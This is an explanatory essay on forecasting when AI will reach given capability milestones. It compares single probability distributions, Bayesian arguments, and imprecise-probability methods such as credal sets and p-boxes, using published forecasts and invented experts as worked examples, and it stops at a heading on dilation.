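# Possibility measures and belief functions for forecasting AI timelines under deep uncertainty

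## What AI timeline forecasts say and what a single probability leaves out

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of capability, such as the ability to do all of a software engineer's work. Governments, companies and research funders use these estimates to decide how soon they need to prepare. Most forecasters give one probability ("50% by 2033") or one distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the years and usually leaves some for "never". Statisticians and computer scientists have also developed formats that give each event a lower and an upper value, for cases where the evidence is too thin to support one exact figure. The main ones are sets of probabilities, possibility measures and belief functions. Few people have applied them to AI timelines, although the evidence there is very thin.

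### The parts of a forecast

An AI timeline forecast needs a milestone, a level of capability defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether AI has reached it. The forecaster then gives a cumulative probability for one or more years, meaning the probability that the milestone arrives in that year or earlier. For example, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather code without human engineers than without AI. He gives a 60% probability that it arrives by January 2030 and 80% that it arrives by January 2035. This implies a 20% probability that it arrives between those dates and a 20% probability that it arrives later or never.

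In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a 2012–13 survey in which they asked people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 answered. The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, calls this the fixed-probabilities framing. It also uses the reverse, giving respondents a year and asking for a probability.

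Both forms ought to trace the same curve. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that framing effects can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years with no change in the definition. (Theirs is a review for the research organisation RAND; language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers directed and checked it.)

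A forecast is hard to use if it doesn't define what it predicts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich ended a list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich did not define AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Lee asks how anyone will score the prediction a year from now. The question is fair, especially for Benaich, because he scores his own predictions. Of his ten from the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

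### How far current forecasts differ

Four groups publish forecasts that people often compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of forecasting political questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published on AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view as of 10 November 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, including nearly 2,000 on its AGI question, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the combined forecast on that question as of February 2026.

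| Forecast | Milestone | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
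| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | "Likely" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
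| Metaculus, February 2026, via 80,000 Hours | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

Part of this spread comes from the definitions. In the 2023 survey, the median date moves by 69 years when the question changes from tasks to occupations, although, as 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus test too strict because it requires robotic skill, and too lax because a system unable to do most remote jobs could pass it. The way analysts combine individual survey answers also shifts the dates.

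The panel's 2050 is also a median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that condition, the date would be later. For a single person with those numbers, the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Medians over many people need not combine this way, so this is only a rough guide, but the panel's 2050 and the Metaculus 2033 are different quantities.

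Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires more ability than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's question has a cost limit, and it concerns the year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than the year it arrives. A footnote to the institute's post also words the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and the two forecasts were made half a year apart. Still, the gap seems too large for these differences to explain. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and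 looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. One of the panel's own forecasts was nearly reached while the survey was still open. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These results are some reason to lean towards the earlier dates, but they are weak evidence about 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate on for the distant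 milestones.

A median date also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in the experts' forecasts across all the panel's questions and found that about half came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own answer, which can have very different causes.

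### Chance and lack of knowledge

AI timelines involve both chance and lack of knowledge. Chance is the variability that would remain for someone who understood a process completely, as in the toss of a fair coin. Lack of knowledge is uncertainty that more information would remove. An earthquake that cuts off the supply of chips in 2029 can reasonably be treated as a matter of chance. Whether today's methods could reach a given milestone with enough computing power is a matter of lack of knowledge, because the question already has an answer that we don't know.

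A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A sensible person might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses and to a visibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. If each coin then lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the probability for the well-tested coin hardly changes. For the bent coin, a person who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now say (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%.

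"50% by 2045" is ambiguous in this way. One forecaster may arrive at it from a lot of good evidence that happens to balance, and another because she has no idea and 50% seems the least committal answer. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Readers could not tell from either number how much evidence he had for it.

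Defenders of the single probability reply that the forecaster's full distribution over the possible biases records the difference between the coins, and that this difference shows as soon as new tosses come in. A forecaster who knows little can use a broad distribution, as Toby Ord recommends for AI timelines. This works well for coins because anyone can list the possible biases, but it is harder when people doubt the model that generates the distribution.

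The AI Futures model gave a 70% probability that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. That seems reasonable, but the published 60% now combines the model's output with an allowance for the model being wrong, and a reader who has only the 60% cannot separate the two.

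Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI's own contribution had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given a factor that high by November a probability of less than 4%. An outcome that unlikely can still happen by chance, and the 1.7 rests on a loose estimate, since METR would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters still looked for a flaw in the model rather than attributing the result to bad luck, but they reached no strong conclusion.

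Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities that go into the model, or how to value the outcomes. The first two apply to AI timelines, while the third bears more on decisions than on dates. Forecasters disagree about whether present methods will scale far enough and how much AI will speed up its own development. Even those who share a model, as the AI Futures forecasters do, put different numbers into it.

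### Two numbers for each event

A forecaster in this position could give each event a lower and an upper value. The lower value measures how far the evidence supports the event. The upper value measures how far the evidence leaves the event open, and it equals 1 minus the lower value of the event's negation. For heads on the well-tested coin, both values are about 0.5. For heads on the bent coin, they could be 0 and 1, which would mean the forecaster has no evidence either way. Not every published range is a pair of this kind. The 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give may instead span the exact probabilities of several authors.

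Two invented experts will serve to compare the theories. Both are forecasting the same milestone, under the same definition, and its arrival can fall in one of four periods:

- E (early): by the end of 2030
- M (middle): 2031–2045
- L (late): 2046–2100
- X: after 2100 or never

These four make up the frame, the complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes under consideration. The list would be incomplete without X, and some survey respondents do choose such an option. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never" when asked for the year in which the probability would reach 90%, and the published averages exclude them.

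In this made-up example, Expert 1 is at least 0.4 sure of E and at least 0.8 sure of E or M. Expert 2 is at least 0.3 sure of L and at least 0.7 sure of M or L.

Expert 1 is at least 0.4 sure of E, so the lower value for E is 0.4. Neither of Expert 1's two statements supports any outcome that excludes E, so the upper value is 1. A single probability of 0.4 would have implied a 0.6 probability that the milestone does not arrive by the end of 2030, which Expert 1 has not claimed. Expert 2 has offered nothing in favour of E, so the lower value is 0, and is at least 0.7 sure of periods that exclude E, so the upper value is 0.3.

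The experts' ranges for E, 0.4 to 1 and 0 to 0.3, do not overlap, so no single probability of E fits both. The same is true of arrival by the end of 2045, for which Expert 1 gives 0.8 to 1 and Expert 2 gives 0 to 0.7. Their ranges for arrival by 2100, 0.8 to 1 and 0.7 to 1, do overlap. Both experts admit considerable ignorance, but they still contradict each other about the next two decades.

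## The case for a single probability distribution

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. They would ask both invented experts for one number for each of the four periods, however rough, with the numbers summing to 1, which is more than the experts have offered. An expert who knows little should give a wide distribution, with a good deal of probability in every period.

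A single probability distribution has practical advantages. It is enough to calculate the expected loss from a decision, Bayes' theorem determines how to update it on new evidence, and forecasting tournaments already score single probabilities. Bayesians also deny that ignorance needs a second kind of number, because the distribution already represents it. There are also two well-known arguments for the stronger claim that any other format is inconsistent.

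### The Dutch book argument

The first argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about bets. A ticket pays 1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 (event E) and nothing otherwise. In this argument, a forecaster's probability for E is her fair price for the ticket, the one price at which she would either buy or sell it.

Suppose her fair price is 0.5 for this ticket and 0.6 for a ticket on the opposite outcome. An opponent sells her both for 1.1. Exactly one pays out, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.1 whatever happens. If her prices had summed to 0.9, the opponent would have bought both tickets from her, and she would again have lost 0.1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. She can avoid one only if the two prices sum to 1.

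The same method works on combinations. If she prices E at 0.3, M at 0.3 and "E or M" at 0.5, an opponent can sell her the two separate tickets for 0.6 and buy the combined ticket from her for 0.5. The payouts cancel in every period and she is 0.1 poorer, so the price of "E or M" has to be the sum of the other two. These are the ordinary rules of probability. Prices that follow them also protect her from a finite collection of bets that loses money in every outcome. Such a collection would have a negative expected gain, but by her own numbers every bet at these prices, and so every finite collection of them, has an expected gain of zero.

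A version of the argument applies to updating on evidence. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a button. Either each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, or the button never makes a sound. He keeps these weights however many silent presses he observes, so he always gives the next press a 25% chance of making a sound. That implies a 1 − 0.75³ = 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But he also gives a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, which leaves at most 50% for hearing one. An opponent can exploit the difference. If he moved weight to the second hypothesis after each silent press, as Bayes' theorem requires, he would get 44% whether he calculated press by press or directly from the two hypotheses. People who average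 several models of AI progress also have to shift weight away from the models that predicted the earliest dates as each year passes without the milestone.

The rival theories drop the premise that a person must buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Expert 1 could offer to buy a ticket on E for at most 0.4 and sell one for at least 1, and to buy the opposite ticket for 0 and sell it for at least 0.6. An opponent who sells Expert 1 both tickets receives 0.4 and pays out 1, while an opponent who buys both pays 1.6 and receives 1. Expert 1 therefore avoids a sure loss without having a single probability for E.

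Bayesians reply that people who decline a bet still have to make decisions. A funder has to either start a ten-year programme or not, and the choice amounts to taking one side of a bet on the arrival date. This is true, but the choice shows only that the funder's probability lies on one side of some threshold, and many different distributions would have led to the same choice.

### Cox's theorem

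The physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that does not involve money at all. He started from requirements on how plausible a proposition is, given some information:

1. The plausibility of a proposition is one real number.
2. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
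4. If there are several ways to work out a plausibility, they all give the same result.

Under the second requirement, a rule F combines two plausibilities. There are two ways to build up "A and B and C", and by the fourth requirement they must agree, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is smooth and increasing, it becomes multiplication once plausibilities are rescaled suitably. This gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), with certainty at 1 and impossibility at 0. Negating A twice gives A back, which together with the product rule and another rescaling gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Since "or" can be written using "and" and "not", the remaining rules follow.

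Cox left some of his mathematical assumptions unstated. Joseph Halpern published a counterexample in 1999, and other authors have proposed extra conditions that exclude it. The larger dispute is about the first requirement. Belief functions and possibility theory use two numbers per proposition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It still wouldn't apply if their users kept only the lower number. Expert 2's lower value is 0 for E and 0.7 for "not E", while someone with no evidence would give 0 for both. The lower value for E therefore doesn't determine the lower value for "not E", which violates the third requirement.

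Both arguments assume that one number per proposition is enough, so they are convincing against someone who accepts this and then breaks the rules of probability, but much weaker against someone who doubts it. They also leave open which distribution to choose, since a forecaster who gives E a probability of 0.01 and one who gives it 0.99 can both be consistent.

### How wide the distribution should be

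In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks most people should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines, rather than a short or long timeline. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, with a 10% chance on either side. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives in the next five years. If this were the milestone in the running example, E would get just under 0.2, X somewhat more than 0.1, and M and L would share the rest.

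Ord's main reason for a broad distribution is that experts disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A forecaster with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that equally capable people who disagree are seeing things more clearly, although between equals this happens half the time. Many of these people also come from different fields, and no individual is well placed to judge the evidence and rules of thumb they use.

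Ord adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a reputation for short timelines. His distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord expects almost anyone who heard "4 years" to take it to mean between 3 and 5 years, so he recommends against summarising such a distribution with one date.

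This is a good argument against narrow distributions, but it doesn't determine the exact shape. Someone could accept all of it and choose a median of 2034 or 2045. Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. But a reader who sees only the mixture can't tell how much of its width comes from disagreement among the three and how much from each one's own uncertainty.

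### Davidson's estimate from 2021

Davidson's report gives a method for choosing a distribution for something that has never happened. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, where AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much work has gone into AI and that AGI has not yet arrived. Davidson asks what probability the person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

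In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession treats all values of that chance as equally likely at the start. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this comes to 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

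Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, which the forecaster chooses. He also added a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how strongly the estimate resists new evidence. After n failures, the probability for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

Davidson's central choice was N = 300 and v = 1. After 64 years of failure, the yearly chance of success falls only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of at least one success in the next sixteen years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. The fall is small because someone who started at 1/300 did not expect success within 64 years. He concluded that failure so far is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon.

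The 1/300 came from comparisons with other kinds of project, which Davidson calls reference classes. He listed eleven goals that scientific fields had pursued and reached, which took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have had roughly a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a figure below 1/130. He thought all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

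Trials can also be defined by research effort or computing power instead of calendar years. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. With trials based on the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, it was 15%. For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. The result was 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave results from 1% to 18%.

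In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, according to the *Timeline of AI timelines*. Most forecasts for 2036 have since moved far above 10%. Ord's median of 2038 implies a little under 50% by 2036, and the February 2026 Metaculus forecast gave a 50% chance by 2033. Ord also reports that the average forecast time to AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. These forecasts use different milestones, but that can't explain a change this large.

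The change shows how easily one could misread the range of 1% to 18%. That range covers different inputs to the model with the evidence held fixed, and was not a prediction of where an informed forecaster's probability would be five years later. The change doesn't show that Davidson made a mistake, because he deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, and he expected readers to adjust his figure for such evidence.

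### Resilience

The resilience of a probability is how little new evidence would change it. Bayesians use resilience to answer the complaint that a single number doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. The 50% for the well-tested coin is resilient, unlike the 50% for the bent coin.

In Davidson's model, the number of virtual successes sets the resilience. The table shows three forecasters who all start with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then see AI research fail for 50 and for 100 years.

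| Virtual successes | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Davidson found the first row reasonable only for someone who knew that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. The last row would suit someone with many very similar projects to compare AGI with. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

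The same idea separates two forecasts of 0.5. Suppose that Ana and Ben, two more invented forecasters, both give a 0.5 probability of arrival by the end of 2045 and a 0.5 probability that present methods can reach the milestone. Ana thinks nearly everything depends on whether they can, so her forecast would be 0.9 if they can and 0.1 if they can't, which averages to 0.5. Ben thinks other methods would probably take over, so his would be 0.55 and 0.45. An experiment that settled the question would move Ana's forecast by 0.4 and Ben's by 0.05. Each of them can publish this figure alongside the 0.5, and it comes from an ordinary probability distribution over the milestone and the result of the experiment.

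So the Bayesian is right that probability theory can tell the two forecasts apart. A forecaster who reports resilience gives much more useful information than one who reports only "50%". But resilience isn't quite the same as the amount of evidence behind a forecast. Ana's probability is fragile partly because she has a definite view about what matters. Someone who has no idea what matters might also say 0.5 and be unable to name any finding before 2045 that would change her mind, so her forecast would look resilient even though she knows less than Ana. This problem doesn't arise with the coins, because everyone agrees that the relevant evidence is more tosses.

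A wide distribution can also be resilient. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Ord in August 2026, Ord's median was 2038, the same as in March, although he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

### When equal weights depend on the question

A harder problem arises when a forecaster has almost no evidence. The traditional advice, the principle of indifference, is to give every outcome equal probability if there is no reason to favour one. In the running example, each of the four periods, including E, gets 0.25. But the forecaster could equally have asked whether the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, which has two possible answers, so E would get 0.5. If the forecaster instead gave equal weight to each calendar year from 2027 to 2100, E would get 4/74, or about 0.05, and X would get zero.

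This is partition dependence, meaning that the answer changes with how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Someone who gave E a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1 would give the same pair under all three divisions.

Laplace's rule has the same defect. With one-year trials, it gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years of research, since 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. With two-year trials, the decade has five trials and the chance is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. With monthly trials, it has 120 and the chance is over 99%.

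Bayesians reply that nobody should use equal weights here, because we already know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson showed that using this knowledge stops the length of a trial from mattering in his model. Suppose that past projects suggest a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability must then be 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly trials. Both choices give the same chance of success in the first ten years, about 5.3%.

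This reply is good but incomplete. Partition dependence refutes a rule for choosing distributions, and Bayesians can do without that rule. But they then need enough knowledge to pick out one distribution, and for AI timelines they seem to lack it. Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability gives probabilities from 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036, even with yearly trials and everything else fixed. The choice of whether to define trials by years, research effort or computing power changes the central estimate by nearly a factor of four, and no past project shows which definition is right.

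Bayesians can also average over these choices, as Davidson did, but they then have to justify the weights. He set his by intuition, at 30% for each kind of trial. If he had counted two versions of the computing-power trials separately and given all four versions equal weight, computing power would have counted for more and his 8% would have been somewhat higher. This effect is far smaller than the jump from 0.25 to 0.5 for E and would change few decisions. Still, the 8% depends partly on how he sorted his uncertainty into categories, and readers need the published range of 1% to 18% to see how much the other choices matter.

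## The case for sets of probabilities with lower and upper bounds

Davidson averaged the versions of his model to get 8%. He could instead have kept every distribution that he found reasonable and reported the lowest and highest probability that any of them gave to AGI by 2036. Philosophers call such a collection a credal set, meaning the set of distributions that the evidence does not rule out. The lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions give an event are its lower and upper probabilities.

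The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Every member has an exact probability for every event, and the forecaster believes only what all the members agree on. If their probabilities for an event run from 0.1 to 0.4, she reports that range instead of averaging them.

### From two statements to a set

If e, m, l and x are the probabilities of the four periods, Expert 1's two statements give a credal set that contains every distribution for which

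e ≥ 0.4 and e + m ≥ 0.8,

where the four numbers are not negative and sum to 1. The lower probability of E is therefore 0.4. Its upper probability is 1, because a distribution that puts everything on E satisfies both conditions. That same distribution gives M a probability of 0. At least 0.4 has to go to E, so M can have at most 0.6. L and X share at most 0.2. The same steps give the ranges for Expert 2, who is at least 0.3 sure of L and at least 0.7 sure of M or L.

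| Event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E (by end of 2030) | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| M (2031–2045) | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.7 |
| L (2046–2100) | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| X (after 2100 or never) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| E or M (by end of 2045) | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.7 |

The rule that an event's upper value is 1 minus the lower value of its negation follows directly, because a distribution that gives the event probability p gives the negation 1 − p. (A possibility measure, which the next section explains, is a special kind of upper probability.)

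Lower probabilities don't add up the way ordinary probabilities do. Expert 1's lower probabilities are 0.4 for E and 0 for M, but 0.8 for "E or M", because the expert is confident that the milestone will arrive by 2045 but much less sure when.

The set also contains more information than the ranges for the four periods. A distribution with 0.7 on E, 0 on M and 0.15 on each of L and X falls within all four of Expert 1's ranges, but it gives "E or M" only 0.7, so it isn't in the set. If Expert 1 also thought M at least as likely as L, that judgment would rule out more distributions without changing any of the four ranges. Experts who publish only a range for each period therefore leave out some of what they know.

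Ranges can arise even when every judgement is exact. Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone needs both a new training method and a large increase in electricity supply, and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. If she has no idea how the two are related, the probability of getting both is at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.6. Reporting 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 would assume that they are independent, which nothing in her evidence supports.

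### Prices for a bet

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets lower and upper probabilities as separate buying and selling prices, like those in the reply to the Dutch book argument. The lower probability of E is the highest price at which a forecaster would buy a ticket on E, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one.

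The same rule about negations holds for these prices. Someone who sells a ticket on E for 0.7 gains 0.7 if E fails and loses 0.3 if E happens. Buying a ticket on "not E" for 0.3 leads to the same gain and loss. A person's lowest selling price for E must therefore be 1 minus their highest buying price for "not E".

A forecaster's prices protect her from a sure loss if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Someone who adopted both experts' prices would have no such protection, because the experts' ranges for E don't overlap. She would sell a ticket on E for 0.3 and buy it back for 0.4, losing 0.1 each time. Walley also requires each price to reflect what the others imply. Someone who would pay 0.4 for E and 0.3 for M should be willing to pay 0.7 for "E or M". If she offers only 0.5, nobody can exploit her, but she has understated her opinion.

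At a price of 0.7, Expert 1 neither buys nor sells, which is different from thinking that 0.7 is fair. Someone who thought 0.7 was fair would buy at 0.69, but Expert 1 would not.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that people may refuse all but extremely favourable bets, so we may learn little about their beliefs from their buying and selling prices. We learn more from a single price at which they have to take either side. The philosopher Mark Kaplan had already argued that someone who says 0.8 only because she has to name a number doesn't have a reason for 0.8. Both points seem right. Walley's prices give the lower and upper bounds a clear meaning, but asking a cautious expert for bets may be a poor way to find them. Refusing bets can also cost money, and Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from a pair of bets that rational people need exact probabilities.

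### A yearly chance between 2% and 15%

Another hypothetical forecaster thinks that, from the start of 2027, the milestone has the same chance h of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. Her evidence shows only that h is between 2% and 15%. The probability of arrival within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Arrival by the end of | At 2% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 (4 years) | 0.08 | 0.48 |
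| 2045 (19 years) | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 2100 (74 years) | 0.78 | over 0.99 |

She can plot the two columns as curves that rise with the date. Every yearly chance between 2% and 15% gives a curve between them. Engineers call a pair of bounding cumulative curves a probability box, or p-box. The gap between the curves shows the range of probabilities for any year and the range of dates for any probability. The median arrival year, for example, could be anything from 2031 to 2061.

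A p-box is easy to publish and works well for questions of the form "by what year?". It works less well for a period between two dates, because many different credal sets have the same bounding curves. The probability of M, arrival in 2031–2045, depends on which of them the forecaster has in mind:

| What the forecaster assumes | Probability of M |
|---|---|
| The yearly chance is constant, between 2% and 15% | 0.24 to 0.52 |
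| The yearly chance can change from year to year within that range | 0.14 to 0.84 |
| Any cumulative curve between the two is possible | 0 to 0.88 |

If the annual chance is constant, the value is highest when that chance is about 10%. It is lower at 15% because the milestone is more likely to have arrived before 2031. A reader with only the p-box would have to use the last row.

A Bayesian would ask this forecaster for a distribution over the yearly chance. If she treats every value from 2% to 15% as equally likely, E gets a probability of 0.29. But she could instead describe her uncertainty by the average waiting time, which is 1/h, or about 7 to 50 years. If she treats every waiting time in that range as equally likely, E gets 0.17. This difference is another case of partition dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general argument of this form by Jake Chandler.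 The credal set gives E a range of 0.08 to 0.48 under either description.

### How exactly to state a median

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, Anthony DiGiovanni doubted that forecasters' intuitions could determine the forecast's inputs precisely enough. Intuitive estimates work well in some areas because people get feedback and improve, but AGI forecasters get very little feedback on the event itself. The event is also radically unprecedented, and well-informed people still disagree about it.

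DiGiovanni was not asking for wider distributions. A forecaster can spread her probability over a century and still be too exact about the median. Ord's broad distribution, for example, has a median of 2038.

One commenter replied that this was an argument against assigning probabilities to unprecedented events in general, not to AI in particular. Being unprecedented is a matter of degree, and forecasters have done reasonably well on questions about increasingly unprecedented events. The commenter also said that a range isn't a probability, since DiGiovanni wouldn't state a median.

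DiGiovanni answered that beliefs about AGI should still be probabilistic, but less exact, and that the range of probabilities should widen gradually as events become less like anything before them. Good track records show that people can forecast with some precision in certain areas. It is unclear how far this precision carries over to AGI, and success at predicting progress in weaker systems is only indirect evidence.

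One of the forecast's authors agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs precisely, but valued the work for offering a new framework for thinking about timelines and for making the reasoning behind the forecast transparent. Asked what forecasters should do instead, DiGiovanni described someone choosing a median for some quantity who wavers between 40 and 50. If she can find no reason to prefer either, or has reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger, she should keep both values and everything between them. Forecasters can still reject some values. DiGiovanni thought that AI was progressing fast enough to make a median of 2060 for AGI unreasonable compared with 2030, but trusted this intuition only because it rested on a lot of reading about timelines.

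In reply, the author defends building the model, which DiGiovanni also valued, but not publishing a single median from it. If the authors think several medians are equally well supported, a range would describe their view more accurately. The commenter's point about track records is stronger, because it could justify a narrow range. But Todd's scoring of recent forecasts showed a mixed track record for AI, and it covered only a short period with measurable outcomes.

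### Updating the set

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster drops any distribution that gave it a probability of zero and updates each of the others with Bayes' theorem. The updated distributions form her new set.

Suppose 2030 ends without the milestone. One distribution in Expert 1's set gave 0.4 to E and 0.6 to M, and now gives M a probability of 1. Another gave 0.8 to E and 0.2 to L, and now gives M a probability of 0. Expert 1's range for M, which was 0 to 0.6, becomes 0 to 1. The ranges for L and X also become 0 to 1.

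This happens because Expert 1's two statements didn't cover what would follow if E failed, even though Expert 1 was at least 0.8 sure of arrival by 2045. An expert who wants a useful forecast in 2031 needs to add a statement now, such as being at least 0.5 sure of M if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030.

### Dilation

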